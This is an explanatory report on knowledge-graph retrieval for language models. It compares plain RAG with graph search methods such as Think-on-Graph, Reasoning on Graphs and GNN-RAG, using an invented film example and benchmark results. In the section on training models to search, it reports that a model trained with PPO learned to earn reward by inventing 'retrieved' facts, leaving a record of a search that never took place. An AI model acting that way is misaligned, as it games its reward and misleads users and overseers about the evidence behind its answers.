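# Knowledge graphs in retrieval for language models: do they make answers more reliable?

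## How language models retrieve facts, and what a knowledge graph adds

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches material relevant to a question and adds it to a language model's input before the model writes its answer. Most RAG systems fetch passages of text. Some fetch facts from a knowledge graph, which stores them as entities joined by named relations, or use the graph to choose which passages to fetch. People who build graph-based systems expect them to find the right facts more often, better handle questions that require linking several facts, and leave a record that a person can check.

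### Answering from parametric memory

Without retrieval, a language model answers from its parametric memory, the information stored in its parameters during training. This memory stops changing when training ends. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that it can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that it doesn't contain a client's files or yesterday's news.

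A model in this position often produces a plausible answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not stored one cannot work it out. The paper derives that, after the first stage of training, the rate of false statements about such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

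Gaps in what models have stored explain less of the problem than they once did. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the crucial name and saw whether it could supply the name. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions about it, two of them with subject and object swapped. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when answering directly, and 11–12% even when they reasoned first. Recall was worst for obscure facts. When answering directly, Gemini-3-Pro recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, but 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth.

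Newer models answer more factual questions correctly but still miss many. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, which models must answer without documents or tools. The highest accuracy at the time was 39%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 68%. The real gain is larger than the difference between these figures, because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Some models have also become much better at abstaining, which is safer than inventing an answer but still leaves the question unanswered. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are outright wrong rather than partial answers or refusals. GPT-5's rate was 81% in 2025, and the lowest is now Gemini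 4 Argon's, at 4%.

### Plain RAG, step by step

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and current systems still use most of their procedure. Before taking any questions, they cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. They then used a neural network called an encoder to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

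When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into an embedding too. Training has adjusted the encoders so that a question and a passage that answers it receive similar lists. The program measures similarity with the inner product: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If q(x) is the embedding of question x and d(z) the embedding of passage z, the retriever gives the passage a probability of

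p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) ).

The program keeps the k highest-scoring passages (five or ten in Lewis and colleagues' training runs) and passes them with the question to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the question encoder together, but according to Tang and colleagues, the default now is to leave the generator unchanged and put the passages in its prompt. Many systems also run a keyword search alongside the embedding search because embeddings, though good with paraphrases, handle rare names poorly.

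Plain RAG follows this procedure using text passages and similarity search, without a graph. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, Lewis and colleagues' early RAG system answered 44.5% correctly with a 400-million-parameter generator. The best version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters, answered 36.6% correctly without retrieval. Replacing the passages with newer ones also updates a RAG system's knowledge without retraining.

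The main weakness of retrieval-augmented generation is that it depends on the passages the search returns. The generator cannot use a passage the search misses. After a bad search, the answer may be wrong, with nothing else in it to show that the search failed.

### What a knowledge graph is

Researchers still disagree about the definition of a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020), a long tutorial, defines it broadly as a graph of data "intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world", in which nodes represent entities and edges represent relations between them. An edge and the two nodes it connects form a triple, the smallest unit of the graph, which represents one fact. A triple can be written as relation(subject, object), as in directedBy(Northlight, Ana Ruiz).

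Suppose someone asks, "Which river flows through the town where the director of the film Northlight was born?" Northlight is an invented film. Suppose also that a collection of documents contains the five passages below among many thousands of others, and that a knowledge graph holds the matching triples.

| Triple | Source passage |
|---|---|
| directedBy(Northlight, Ana Ruiz) | "Northlight is a drama film directed by Ana Ruiz." |
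| bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Orvale) | "Ana Ruiz, born in Orvale, trained as an actor." |
| liesOn(Orvale, Sorn) | "Orvale, a market town known for its glassworks, lies on the Sorn." |
| filmedIn(Northlight, Brask) | "The crew of the film Northlight spent a winter in the town of Brask." |
| liesOn(Brask, Tell) | "The river Tell flows through the town of Brask." |

The answer is the Sorn, and finding it requires the top three rows. The bottom two rows are distractors that are both true but together lead to the wrong river.

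Two properties of triples matter for reliability. Hogan and colleagues note that a graph represents incomplete information by leaving an edge out. If nobody has recorded where Ruiz was born, the graph has no bornIn edge for Ruiz and nothing to show that one is missing. A triple also links exactly two entities. "This airline flies from Santiago to Arica" involves three, so the graph needs an extra node for the flight, with separate edges to the airline and the two cities. Dates and conditions cause the same problem, and a builder who leaves out the extra node loses part of the fact.

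Knowledge graphs can be curated or extracted. A curated graph is a database that people build and maintain. The usual examples in research are Wikidata and Freebase, both the work of volunteer communities. An extracted graph comes from a program, now generally a language model, that processes a set of documents and writes out the triples it finds. Given the third passage in the table, the program should produce liesOn(Orvale, Sorn), but it might miss the fact, reverse it, or attach it to the wrong town. Extraction has the advantage of working on any documents, including private ones that no curated graph covers. Each triple can also include a pointer to the passage it came from. This record of a fact's source is called its provenance.

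The names of the methods roughly follow this division. KG-RAG methods retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, usually a curated one, and GraphRAG methods retrieve with an extracted graph. Microsoft's well-known system is also called GraphRAG, so this report calls it "Microsoft GraphRAG".

### Three hops to the Sorn

When k is three, plain RAG may return the first, fourth and fifth passages for the Northlight question. The first and fourth, on who directed the film and where the crew worked, score well because both name Northlight. The fifth, on the river Tell, scores well because it repeats "river", "flows through" and "town" almost word for word. The search may miss the passage on Orvale, which mentions no film, director or birth, because nothing in the question favours Orvale over the hundreds of other river towns in a large collection. A generator that receives the three returned passages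 has a film, a town connected with it and a river through that town, and it may well answer "the Tell".

The search is difficult because the name it needs appears only in the result of an earlier search. Test designers call a question like this a bridge question. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) explains that one has to identify an entity in one passage to get to the passage with the answer. Here, the bridging entities are Ana Ruiz and Orvale.

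In the graph, the distance between question and answer is a matter of edges, and wording plays no part in it. A program starts at the node for Northlight and follows directedBy to Ana Ruiz, then bornIn to Orvale, then liesOn to the Sorn. Each step along an edge to a neighbouring entity is a hop, and a question that requires chaining two or more facts is a multi-hop question. The chain as a whole,

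Northlight → directedBy → Ana Ruiz → bornIn → Orvale → liesOn → Sorn,

is a reasoning path: a chain of triples from an entity in the question to a candidate answer. The system can give the generator the triples themselves, or follow their provenance back to the passages and supply those. A program can also follow an edge backwards, for instance from the Sorn to the towns on it. Models answering from memory have more trouble with that direction. In Calderon and colleagues' tests GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran the way the source text did, and 74% when it was reversed.

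The system still has to choose which path to follow through the graph. Northlight → filmedIn → Brask → liesOn → Tell also leads from the film to a river, is shorter, and contains only true triples, but "the town where the director was born" requires directedBy and bornIn. Depending on the system, a language model, a smaller trained network or a scoring formula may make this choice, and it can pick wrongly. The choice is easy with only two edges leaving Northlight, but an entity in a real graph may have hundreds.

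Two other steps can break the chain before any choice arises. Entity linking matches a name in the question to the right node. There might be a novel and a ship called Northlight as well as the film, and although the graph has a separate node for each, the question gives only the name. Entity resolution merges nodes that stand for the same thing under different names, and it matters most in extracted graphs. If one document has "Ana Ruiz" and another "A. M. Ruiz", extraction may create two nodes, one linked to the film and the other to the birthplace, and the path stops after one hop. If merging is too loose and two different people called Ana Ruiz become one node, the path may lead to the wrong town without any sign of an error.

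### The claims, and what would support them

The most general claim for knowledge graphs is that they make answers more precise. *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (2026) is typical in claiming that structured facts improve accuracy by letting the model's answers reflect exact relationships in a domain, although an incomplete or coarse graph will leave out important details. A good test would give the graph system and plain RAG the same generator, the same documents and about the same amount of retrieved text. Good evidence would be the graph system finding more of the needed facts and answering more questions correctly under those conditions. Without these controls, a stronger generator or a longer prompt could account for any gain. A graph can add little where plain retrieval already finds nearly everything, as *Controlled Evaluation of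 Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) found on one set of questions.

The Northlight example illustrates the case for graphs in multi-hop reasoning. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes graph retrieval as following explicit relationships, while plain RAG relies on vector similarity alone. If that is why graphs help, their advantage should be small on one-hop questions and grow with the number of hops. Testing this requires questions that can't be answered by skipping hops. If the Sorn were the only river in the supplied passages, a model could answer "the Sorn" without tracing any relationships. Plain RAG with a single search is also a weak baseline, because a model that can search several times could look up the director, then the birthplace, then the river without a graph.

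Transparency is harder to test. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) claims that graph paths can "constrain and justify" a model's reasoning. A person can check three triples against their sources faster than ten pages of text, but a faithful explanation must also name what caused the answer. If someone changes the last triple to liesOn(Orvale, Tell) and the model still answers "the Sorn", the displayed path did not produce the answer. Even in early retrieval systems, answers did not always depend on the retrieved text. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions, the generator gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. Transparency could be tested by altering or removing the path and seeing whether the answer changes, or by measuring whether people catch more errors when they can see the path.

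### Scores and test questions

Studies in this area often report four scores. Exact match is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. Hits@1 is the share on which the system's top-ranked answer is correct, though in some evaluations a correct answer anywhere in the output counts. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the system's answers that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct answers that the system gave. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and the result is usually multiplied by 100. Tests on documents often compute F1 over the words of a single answer, so a partly correct phrase gets partial credit. Evidence recall is the share of the needed passages or facts that retrieval found.

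Suppose a system replies "Sorn, Tell" to the Northlight question after retrieving the first, fourth and fifth passages. Exact match is 0, because the reply is not identical to "Sorn". Hits@1 is 100, because the first answer is right. One of the two answers is right, so P = 1/2. The only right answer is among them, so R = 1. F1 is therefore 100 × (2 × 1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1), or about 67. Evidence recall is 33, because the system retrieved one of the three passages needed. Anyone who saw only the Hits@1 score would conclude that the system works, but nothing it retrieved connects Ruiz to the Sorn. Tang and colleagues make the related point that scoring only final answers cannot show whether the generator ignored evidence or the retriever never found it.

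Most of the experiments draw their questions from five test sets. Two of them rest on a curated graph, the other three on documents.

- WebQSP consists of questions that web users asked, which Freebase can answer in one or two hops.
- CWQ, short for ComplexWebQuestions, extends WebQSP questions with further conditions, so that some need up to four hops.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, most of them bridge questions that need two passages, and it marks the sentences that support each answer.
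- MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, assembled from single-hop questions.
- MultiHop-RAG asks about news articles, with the evidence for a question spread over two to four of them.

MuSiQue was built because models could answer many earlier multi-hop questions through shortcuts. According to *ConRAG* (2026), its designers combined single-hop questions and kept a combination only if no part could be answered without the answer to the part before, as in "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Trivedi and colleagues found that a model restricted to single-hop reasoning scores 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on comparable older datasets. Each question also comes with one supporting paragraph per hop, so evidence recall can be computed. WebQSP and CWQ have a different bias, because their questions were built around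 facts that Freebase contains. A system that searches Freebase therefore has the answer somewhere in its graph, which few users of a real graph can assume.

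## Think-on-Graph: a language model that searches a graph step by step

In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the language model chooses which edges to follow. It looks at the edges around an entity, picks the promising ones, and repeats the process from the entities they lead to. In many earlier systems, the model only translated the question into a database query, which failed if the graph lacked one of the relations in the query. One of the paper's examples asks about the majority party in Australia. The graph had no "majority party" edge, but the search found a triple naming Anthony Albanese as prime minister, and the model supplied his party from memory. The method needs no training, so it can run with different language models and graphs.

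### The algorithm

A search goes through these steps:

1. The model picks out the entities in the question, and these become the starting nodes.
2. The program lists every relation attached to each current entity, in either direction.
3. The model scores the relations by how useful they look for the question, and the program keeps the best few.
4. The program follows those relations to the neighbouring entities.
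5. The model scores the neighbours, and the program again keeps the best few paths.
6. The model judges whether the paths contain enough to answer the question. If they do, it writes the answer. If they don't, the search returns to step 2, one hop further out.

This is a form of beam search. The beam width, N, is the number of paths the program keeps after each pruning step, and the depth, D, is the maximum number of hops. If each entity has 100 neighbours, a search without pruning would have 10,000 paths after two hops, while a search with N = 3 would have three. The drawback is that the program never returns to a path it has dropped.

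In each round, the model needs up to N calls to score relations, N calls to score neighbours, and one call to judge whether the paths suffice. After D rounds, one more call produces the answer. The maximum is therefore

2ND + D + 1

calls, not counting the one that finds the starting entities. Sun and colleagues set both N and D to 3, which allows 22 calls. Because many searches stop early, the average was 11.2 on WebQSP and 14.3 on CWQ. If the paths still don't suffice at the maximum depth, the model answers from parametric memory alone.

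One variant, ToG-R, lowers the maximum to 13 model calls by picking neighbours at random instead of having the model choose them. Using a small text-similarity model for all the pruning lowers it to four, but with ChatGPT writing the answers, accuracy on WebQSP fell from 76.2% to 66.3%.

### Northlight with a beam of two

Suppose N = 2 and D = 3, and the graph has a few edges not introduced earlier, including livesIn(Ana Ruiz, Brask). The scores below are invented.

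| Round | Relations and scores | Entities reached | Enough to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From Northlight: directedBy 0.6, filmedIn 0.3, starring 0.1 | Ana Ruiz, Brask | No |
| 2 | From Ana Ruiz: bornIn 0.6, livesIn 0.4. From Brask: liesOn 0.7, twinnedWith 0.3 | Orvale, Tell | No |
| 3 | From Orvale: liesOn 0.9, knownFor 0.1. From Tell: flowsInto 0.8, risesIn 0.2 | Sorn, the sea | Yes |

The program keeps the two highest-scoring relations in each round. After round 2, one path has reached a river, but that path goes through the filming location, so a careful model will continue for another round, which finds the Sorn. The search takes nine of a possible 16 calls because each relation it keeps leads to only one neighbour, leaving no choice to make in step 5.

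Now suppose that in round 2 the model gives livesIn 0.6 and bornIn 0.4. The program keeps liesOn and livesIn, drops bornIn, and presents these paths:

Northlight → filmedIn → Brask → liesOn → Tell

Northlight → directedBy → Ana Ruiz → livesIn → Brask

The director is connected to Brask, and Brask lies on the Tell. If the model rates these facts as sufficient, it answers "the Tell", and a true triple supports every step. Otherwise, a third round starts from Brask and the Tell, but neither is one hop from the Sorn.

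A wider beam makes it less likely that a bad score will eliminate the right path. When Sun and colleagues used only the highest-scoring path as evidence, ChatGPT answered 30.1% of a CWQ sample and 46.1% of a WebQSP sample correctly, worse than the 37.6% and 62.0% it achieved without a graph. With three paths, it reached 58.8% and 76.2%.

### What the 2023 results showed

In the main experiments, three language models searched Freebase. The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting without retrieval, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives Hits@1 in percent, using the better of Think-on-Graph and ToG-R in each case.

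| Model | CWQ, no retrieval | CWQ, with graph search | WebQSP, no retrieval | WebQSP, with graph search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 39.1 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 68.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38.8 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 82.6 |

Searching the graph helped every model, and it helped GPT-4 most. Llama-2 with the graph also beat GPT-4 without it. But all three models are far weaker than those of late 2026. Because the baseline had no access to any documents, the results show that looking facts up in Freebase beats answering from memory, but they leave open whether a graph beats plain RAG. When the researchers replaced Freebase with Wikidata, ChatGPT's score fell by about four points on the CWQ sample and eight on the WebQSP sample, probably in part because both test sets were built on Freebase.

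Sun and colleagues also claim that users can trace an answer back through its path and correct the graph. Their example is a question about the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. Think-on-Graph answered "Bright House Field". Its path led to a triple with an outdated name for the stadium, which a user could spot and replace with Spectrum Field, the actual name according to the paper. Without the graph, the same model had answered "Spectrum Field", so using the graph made its answer wrong. The benchmark would still count the wrong answer as correct, because the reference answer came from the same outdated database.

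The path made that error easy to locate, but the paper doesn't measure how often users would notice such errors. Tracing is also less useful for answers that draw on the model's memory, since correcting the graph may not change them. In an analysis of correct answers, roughly 20% came entirely from memory, and about another 7% combined memory with the retrieved paths.

### Going back, and reading the text

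*Plan-on-Graph* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2024) criticized methods of this kind for fixing the breadth of the search in advance and for being unable to correct a wrong step. Its system splits the question into sub-goals, keeps a memory of what it has found, and has the model decide whether to continue or return to an earlier entity. For Northlight, the sub-goals might be to find the director, the director's birthplace and the river there. After the bad pruning decision, the memory would contain no birthplace, so the model would have a reason to go back to Ana Ruiz.

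With GPT-4, Plan-on-Graph scored 87.3% on WebQSP and 75.0% on CWQ, about five points above Think-on-Graph on each. The advantage is less clear with other models. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the two methods on three Qwen models. They were within two points of each other on both test sets with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, but Plan-on-Graph led by 3.5 points on WebQSP and 4.9 on CWQ with the larger, newer Qwen3-235B. Backtracking may help only when the model can detect its own mistakes.

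Triples also often leave out the detail a question asks for. *Think-on-Graph 2.0* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by alternating between graph and text. The system follows relations to a set of neighbouring entities, as before, and then collects the documents linked to each neighbour. It adds to each passage from those documents a short sentence stating the triple that led there, and a small retrieval model compares the passages with the question. Entities whose passages score well stay in the search. The language model then reads the best passages along with the paths. If it can't answer yet, it writes down the clues so far and rewrites the query for the next round. Because the small model prunes the entities, three rounds need at most nine calls to the language model.

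Ma and colleagues also tested plain RAG, using GPT-3.5 to generate the answers in every system. On WebQSP, plain RAG scored 67.9%, Think-on-Graph 76.2% and version 2.0 81.1%. On AdvHotpotQA, a difficult subset of HotpotQA, the scores were 23.7%, 26.3% and 42.9%. Triples alone therefore added little when the questions came from Wikipedia text, and Think-on-Graph did worse there than chain-of-thought prompting without retrieval, which scored 30.8%. The researchers reviewed 50 of version 2.0's AdvHotpotQA results by hand to see where the clues to the correct answers came from. Text alone supplied them in 42% of cases, text and triples together in 32%, and triples alone in 10%. The graph mainly helped by guiding the system to the right documents.

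On AdvHotpotQA, Think-on-Graph 2.0 helped the stronger model less. It raised GPT-3.5's score from 23.1% to 42.9%, but GPT-4o's only from 47.7% to 53.3%. Ma and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to GPT-4o's better memory of Wikipedia. To test the models on material they had not memorized, they wrote 97 multi-hop questions about Chinese companies' 2023 financial statements. Neither model answered any of them correctly without retrieval. With Think-on-Graph 2.0, GPT-3.5 answered 33 correctly and GPT-4o answered 35. Plain RAG with GPT-3.5 also scored zero, but it searched only once.

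### Training a model to search

Think-on-Graph and its two successors rely on prompts. More recent systems use reinforcement learning to train the model to search. A program has the model attempt many questions, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One of these systems, Graph-R1, works on an extracted graph. According to *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Graph-R1 retrieves facts by embedding similarity instead of following edges through a curated graph.

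*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* introduces KG-R1, a system that follows edges in the graph. Its model, Qwen2.5-3B, can query the graph for the relations that lead into or out of an entity, and for the entities at the other end of a relation. Training rewards well-formed queries that return results, searches that retrieve a correct answer, and correct final answers. Search-on-Graph-R1 trains the larger Llama-3.1-8B and gives it a single tool, which returns all the triples around each entity in a list.

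| System | Model | WebQSP | CWQ | Average effort per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 82.6% | 69.5% | 11.2 model calls on WebQSP, 14.3 on CWQ |
| KG-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | 82.8% | 65.3% | 4.2 turns on WebQSP, with a limit of 5 |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 91.7% | 88.7% | 2.3 searches on WebQSP, 4.8 on CWQ |

So small trained models can match or beat GPT-4 on these test sets with fewer steps. The step counts are not quite comparable, because the Search-on-Graph-R1 figures cover only correctly answered questions and exclude the turn in which the model writes its final answer.

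KG-R1 also had an easier search than the table suggests. For each question, the researchers cut out a small piece of Freebase for the model to search, starting from the entities in the question and from the correct answers, so the answer was always nearby. Even so, the model's searches found a correct answer on only 52.1% of CWQ questions, 13 points below its accuracy. It probably supplied many of the other correct answers from memory.

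The training method also mattered. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, accuracy on CWQ fell to 35.7%. The model also learned to earn the reward by inventing "retrieved" facts in the expected format, so a user reading the record would see a search that never took place.

Search-on-Graph-R1 searched the full Freebase database and learned most of its skill by imitation. Each training question comes with a formal query that encodes the correct path. Given this query, a 235-billion-parameter model followed the path with the search tool and recorded its steps for an 8B model to copy. Imitation alone raised the 8B model's score on CWQ to about 86%, and reinforcement learning added roughly two points. Before any training, the 8B model with the search tool scored only about a third on CWQ, below the 42.0% it could reach without a graph, so a weak model that hasn't been trained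 to search can evidently do worse with a graph than without one.

Most organizations' graphs don't come with thousands of questions and their correct paths. Sun, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on Freebase and gave their system the correct starting nodes. They expect lower accuracy when it has to find those nodes itself. WebQSP and CWQ also contain faulty questions. The scores are weak evidence of how well the system would work on graphs that lack the needed facts.

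### Cost and the wrong starting node

A search that begins at the wrong node, such as the novel Northlight instead of the film, can follow true triples to a wrong answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mistakes matter in *S-Path-RAG*. In their system, conventional path-finding algorithms do most of the search, proposing paths of up to about four hops. A small trained network scores the paths, and the system feeds the best ones to the language model as embeddings instead of text. To guard against linking errors, the system keeps several candidate nodes for each name and gives less weight to paths through doubtful candidates.

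The researchers replaced between 20% and 80% of the correct starting entities with similar wrong ones. S-Path-RAG kept 92.1% of its original F1 score, while Reasoning on Graphs, a system that plans its path before searching, kept 80.5%. When they removed the correct starting entity altogether, S-Path-RAG recovered 78.3% F1 by expanding the search to similar entities. They also sorted 200 of the system's failures on WebQSP and CWQ by cause:

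| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Linked a name to the wrong entity | 34% |
| Gave a plausible but wrong path too high a score | 28% |
| Stopped too early | 22% |
| Needed a path longer than the limit | 16% |

Linking errors were the most common cause of failure, even in a system designed to tolerate them. The next two most common causes are the ones that led the Northlight search to the Tell.

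Fu and colleagues' figures for model calls and tokens (words or pieces of words) are harder to use. They report 2.3 calls and 284 tokens per question for S-Path-RAG, against 4.2 calls and 418 tokens for Think-on-Graph with ChatGPT. But Think-on-Graph's own paper reports averages of 11 to 14 calls on the same test sets, and the KG-R1 experiments measured more than 5,000 tokens per question for Think-on-Graph with every Qwen model. The S-Path-RAG paper's worked example also wrongly accepts New York City as the host of the 1976 Summer Olympics, which took place in Montreal.

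## Reasoning on Graphs: planning the path first, and the quality of the test questions

In Think-on-Graph, the model is given the edges around an entity and picks some of them, one hop at a time. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) had the model write out the whole route first. A program then searches the graph for every chain of facts that fits the route, and the model answers from those chains. This takes far fewer model calls than a step-by-step search, but the model first has to learn which relations the graph contains.

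### A plan made of relations

The plan is a relation path, a sequence of relations without any entities. A good plan for the Northlight question is (directedBy, bornIn, liesOn). The system works in three steps:

1. The model proposes three relation paths that might lead to the answer.
2. Starting from the entities in the question, a program follows each relation path through the graph and collects every reasoning path that fits it.
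3. The model reads the collected reasoning paths and writes the answer.

For Northlight, the result might look like this:

| Plan | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| (directedBy, bornIn, liesOn) | Northlight → Ana Ruiz → Orvale → Sorn |
| (directedBy, livesIn, liesOn) | Northlight → Ana Ruiz → Brask → Tell |
| (filmedIn, liesOn) | Northlight → Brask → Tell |

Two of the three chains end at the wrong river, so a majority vote would fail. The model has to choose the chain that matches the question, which is about a birthplace. A single plan can also return several chains. If the film had two directors from different towns, the top plan would lead to a river for each.

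Luo, Li and colleagues left entities out of the plan because facts about entities change often, while the set of relations changes slowly. If someone corrects Ruiz's birthplace, the same plan leads to the new town, and the model doesn't need retraining. But the model plans without access to the graph, so if it writes placeOfBirth where the graph has bornIn, the program finds nothing. Freebase has about 20,000 relations, and an ordinary language model can't supply their names.

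### Training the planner

The method treats the plan as an unknown intermediate step. If q is the question, a the answer, G the graph and z a plan, then

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q),

where the sum runs over all possible plans. P(z | q) is the probability that the model proposes plan z, and P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that it gives the right answer from the chains found with z.

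To get examples of good plans, the researchers took each training question and found the shortest paths in Freebase between the entities in the question and the known answer. They treated all of these as equally good. Training then adjusts the model to maximize

log P(a | q, Z\_K, G) + (1/|Z\*|) Σ log P(z | q),

where Z\* is the set of shortest relation paths, the sum runs over that set, and Z\_K is a selection of K of them. The left-hand term rewards correct answers from the retrieved chains. The right-hand term rewards proposing the shortest paths, and because of the logarithm it drops sharply if the model gives any of them a probability close to zero. One model, Llama-2-7B, learns both tasks.

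The shortest path is not always a sensible plan. Suppose the crew of Northlight had also filmed in Orvale. The shortest path from the film to the Sorn would then be (filmedIn, liesOn), and training would teach the model to look up filming locations when someone asks about a director's birthplace. That plan would give the right answer for this film but a wrong one for most others.

### What the plans added

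Luo, Li and colleagues reported Hits@1 of 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ. The best earlier systems in their comparison had reached 82.1% and 55.7%. These are scores from 2023 with a small model, and their main interest now is historical. The tests in which the researchers removed parts of the system are more informative, because the model stayed the same:

| Version of the system | F1 on WebQSP | F1 on CWQ |
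|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No plans and no retrieved paths | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random paths from the graph | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| Every entity at the end of a retrieved path counts as an answer | 49.6 | 22.3 |

Good plans raised scores by more than 20 points on both test sets. Random paths made results much worse on WebQSP. On CWQ they were slightly better than no paths, contrary to the paper's summary of these results. The last row shows the effect of having the model choose among the chains. Without that step, the system found more of the correct answers but also returned many wrong ones, and precision on CWQ fell from 57.7% to 18.9%.

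The published model also had an unfair advantage. Luo, Li and colleagues trained it on WebQSP and CWQ together, and according to *Simple Is Effective* (2024), some questions appear in both, so the training data contained answers to test questions. For a fair comparison, researchers have since retrained the system on each data set separately. *Reasoning by Exploration* (2025) also uses the same Llama-3.1-8B model for most of the competing systems.

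### Picking the answer before the path

Mavromatis and Karypis (2024), in *GNN-RAG*, turned the order around. Their system first picks candidate answers and then looks for paths that lead to them. A graph neural network does the picking. It gives every entity an embedding and updates all the embeddings in rounds, during which each entity receives messages from its neighbours. In round l, the embedding of entity v becomes

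h\_v(l) = ψ( h\_v(l−1), Σ ω(q, r) · m\_vu(l) ).

The sum runs over the neighbours u of v. The message from u is m\_vu, and ω(q, r) is a weight for how well the connecting relation r matches the question q. The function ψ combines the old embedding with the messages. After three rounds, information from Northlight has reached the Sorn, three hops away. The network then scores each entity as an answer or a non-answer. A program extracts the shortest paths from the question's entities to the best candidates, and a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B uses them to answer the question.

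On WebQSP questions that need two hops, the network retrieved a correct answer 88.5% of the time, against 82.1% for the language model's plans in Reasoning on Graphs. On one-hop questions, the network did worse, at 82.4% against 87.1%. One-hop questions depend mostly on matching the wording to the right relation, which language models do well. In one case, the network missed a relation called "jurisdiction.bodies" when the question asked who makes the laws.

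Graphs should help most on longer questions, and GNN-RAG's advantage there carried over to the final answers. On multi-hop questions, its F1 was 69.8 on WebQSP and 68.2 on CWQ, while Reasoning on Graphs scored 63.3 and 59.3 with the same type of generator. Giving the generator the paths from both methods raised overall F1 on WebQSP from 71.3 to 73.5. Adding paths from a second graph neural network as well lowered it to 72.3.

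Extra paths can mislead a model that would have been right without them. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (Guo, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared these two graph systems with the same kind of fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answering without retrieval. The graph raised the answer's F1 score in 45.64% of cases and lowered it in 16.89%. Scores rose as the number of retrieved paths grew to a moderate level, then fell as irrelevant paths accumulated.

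GNN-RAG also shows why a path can look more convincing than it should. The program finds a path for any candidate the network picks, including a wrong one. If the network had picked the Tell, the generator would have received Northlight → filmedIn → Brask → liesOn → Tell as evidence.

### Letting the model write only real paths

A language model that writes its own reasoning can invent a step. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes this impossible for the path through the graph. Before the model starts, a program lists every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question and stores them in a prefix tree, where paths with the same beginning share a branch.

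The model then writes a path token by token. Normally, it can choose any token in its vocabulary. Here, the program multiplies the probability of each token by 1 if the text so far plus that token is the beginning of a stored path, and by 0 if it isn't:

P(w | q) = Π P(w\_i | q, w\_1…w\_(i−1)) · C(w\_i | w\_1…w\_(i−1)),

where w\_i is the i-th token of the path and C is the factor of 1 or 0. After "Northlight → directedBy →", the only possible continuation is "Ana Ruiz". Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model freely writes a provisional answer. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B produces ten such paths and answers, and a general model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, reads them all and gives the final answer.

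With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 92.2% on WebQSP and 75.8% on CWQ. On WebQSP, it used only two model calls and 231 input tokens per question, while the researchers measured 11.6 calls and 7,069 tokens for Think-on-Graph.

However, the two-hop limit would exclude the correct path from the tree, because the Sorn is three hops from Northlight. The tree would include the path to the Tell, which has only two hops. A three-hop limit would fix this example but make the tree much larger.

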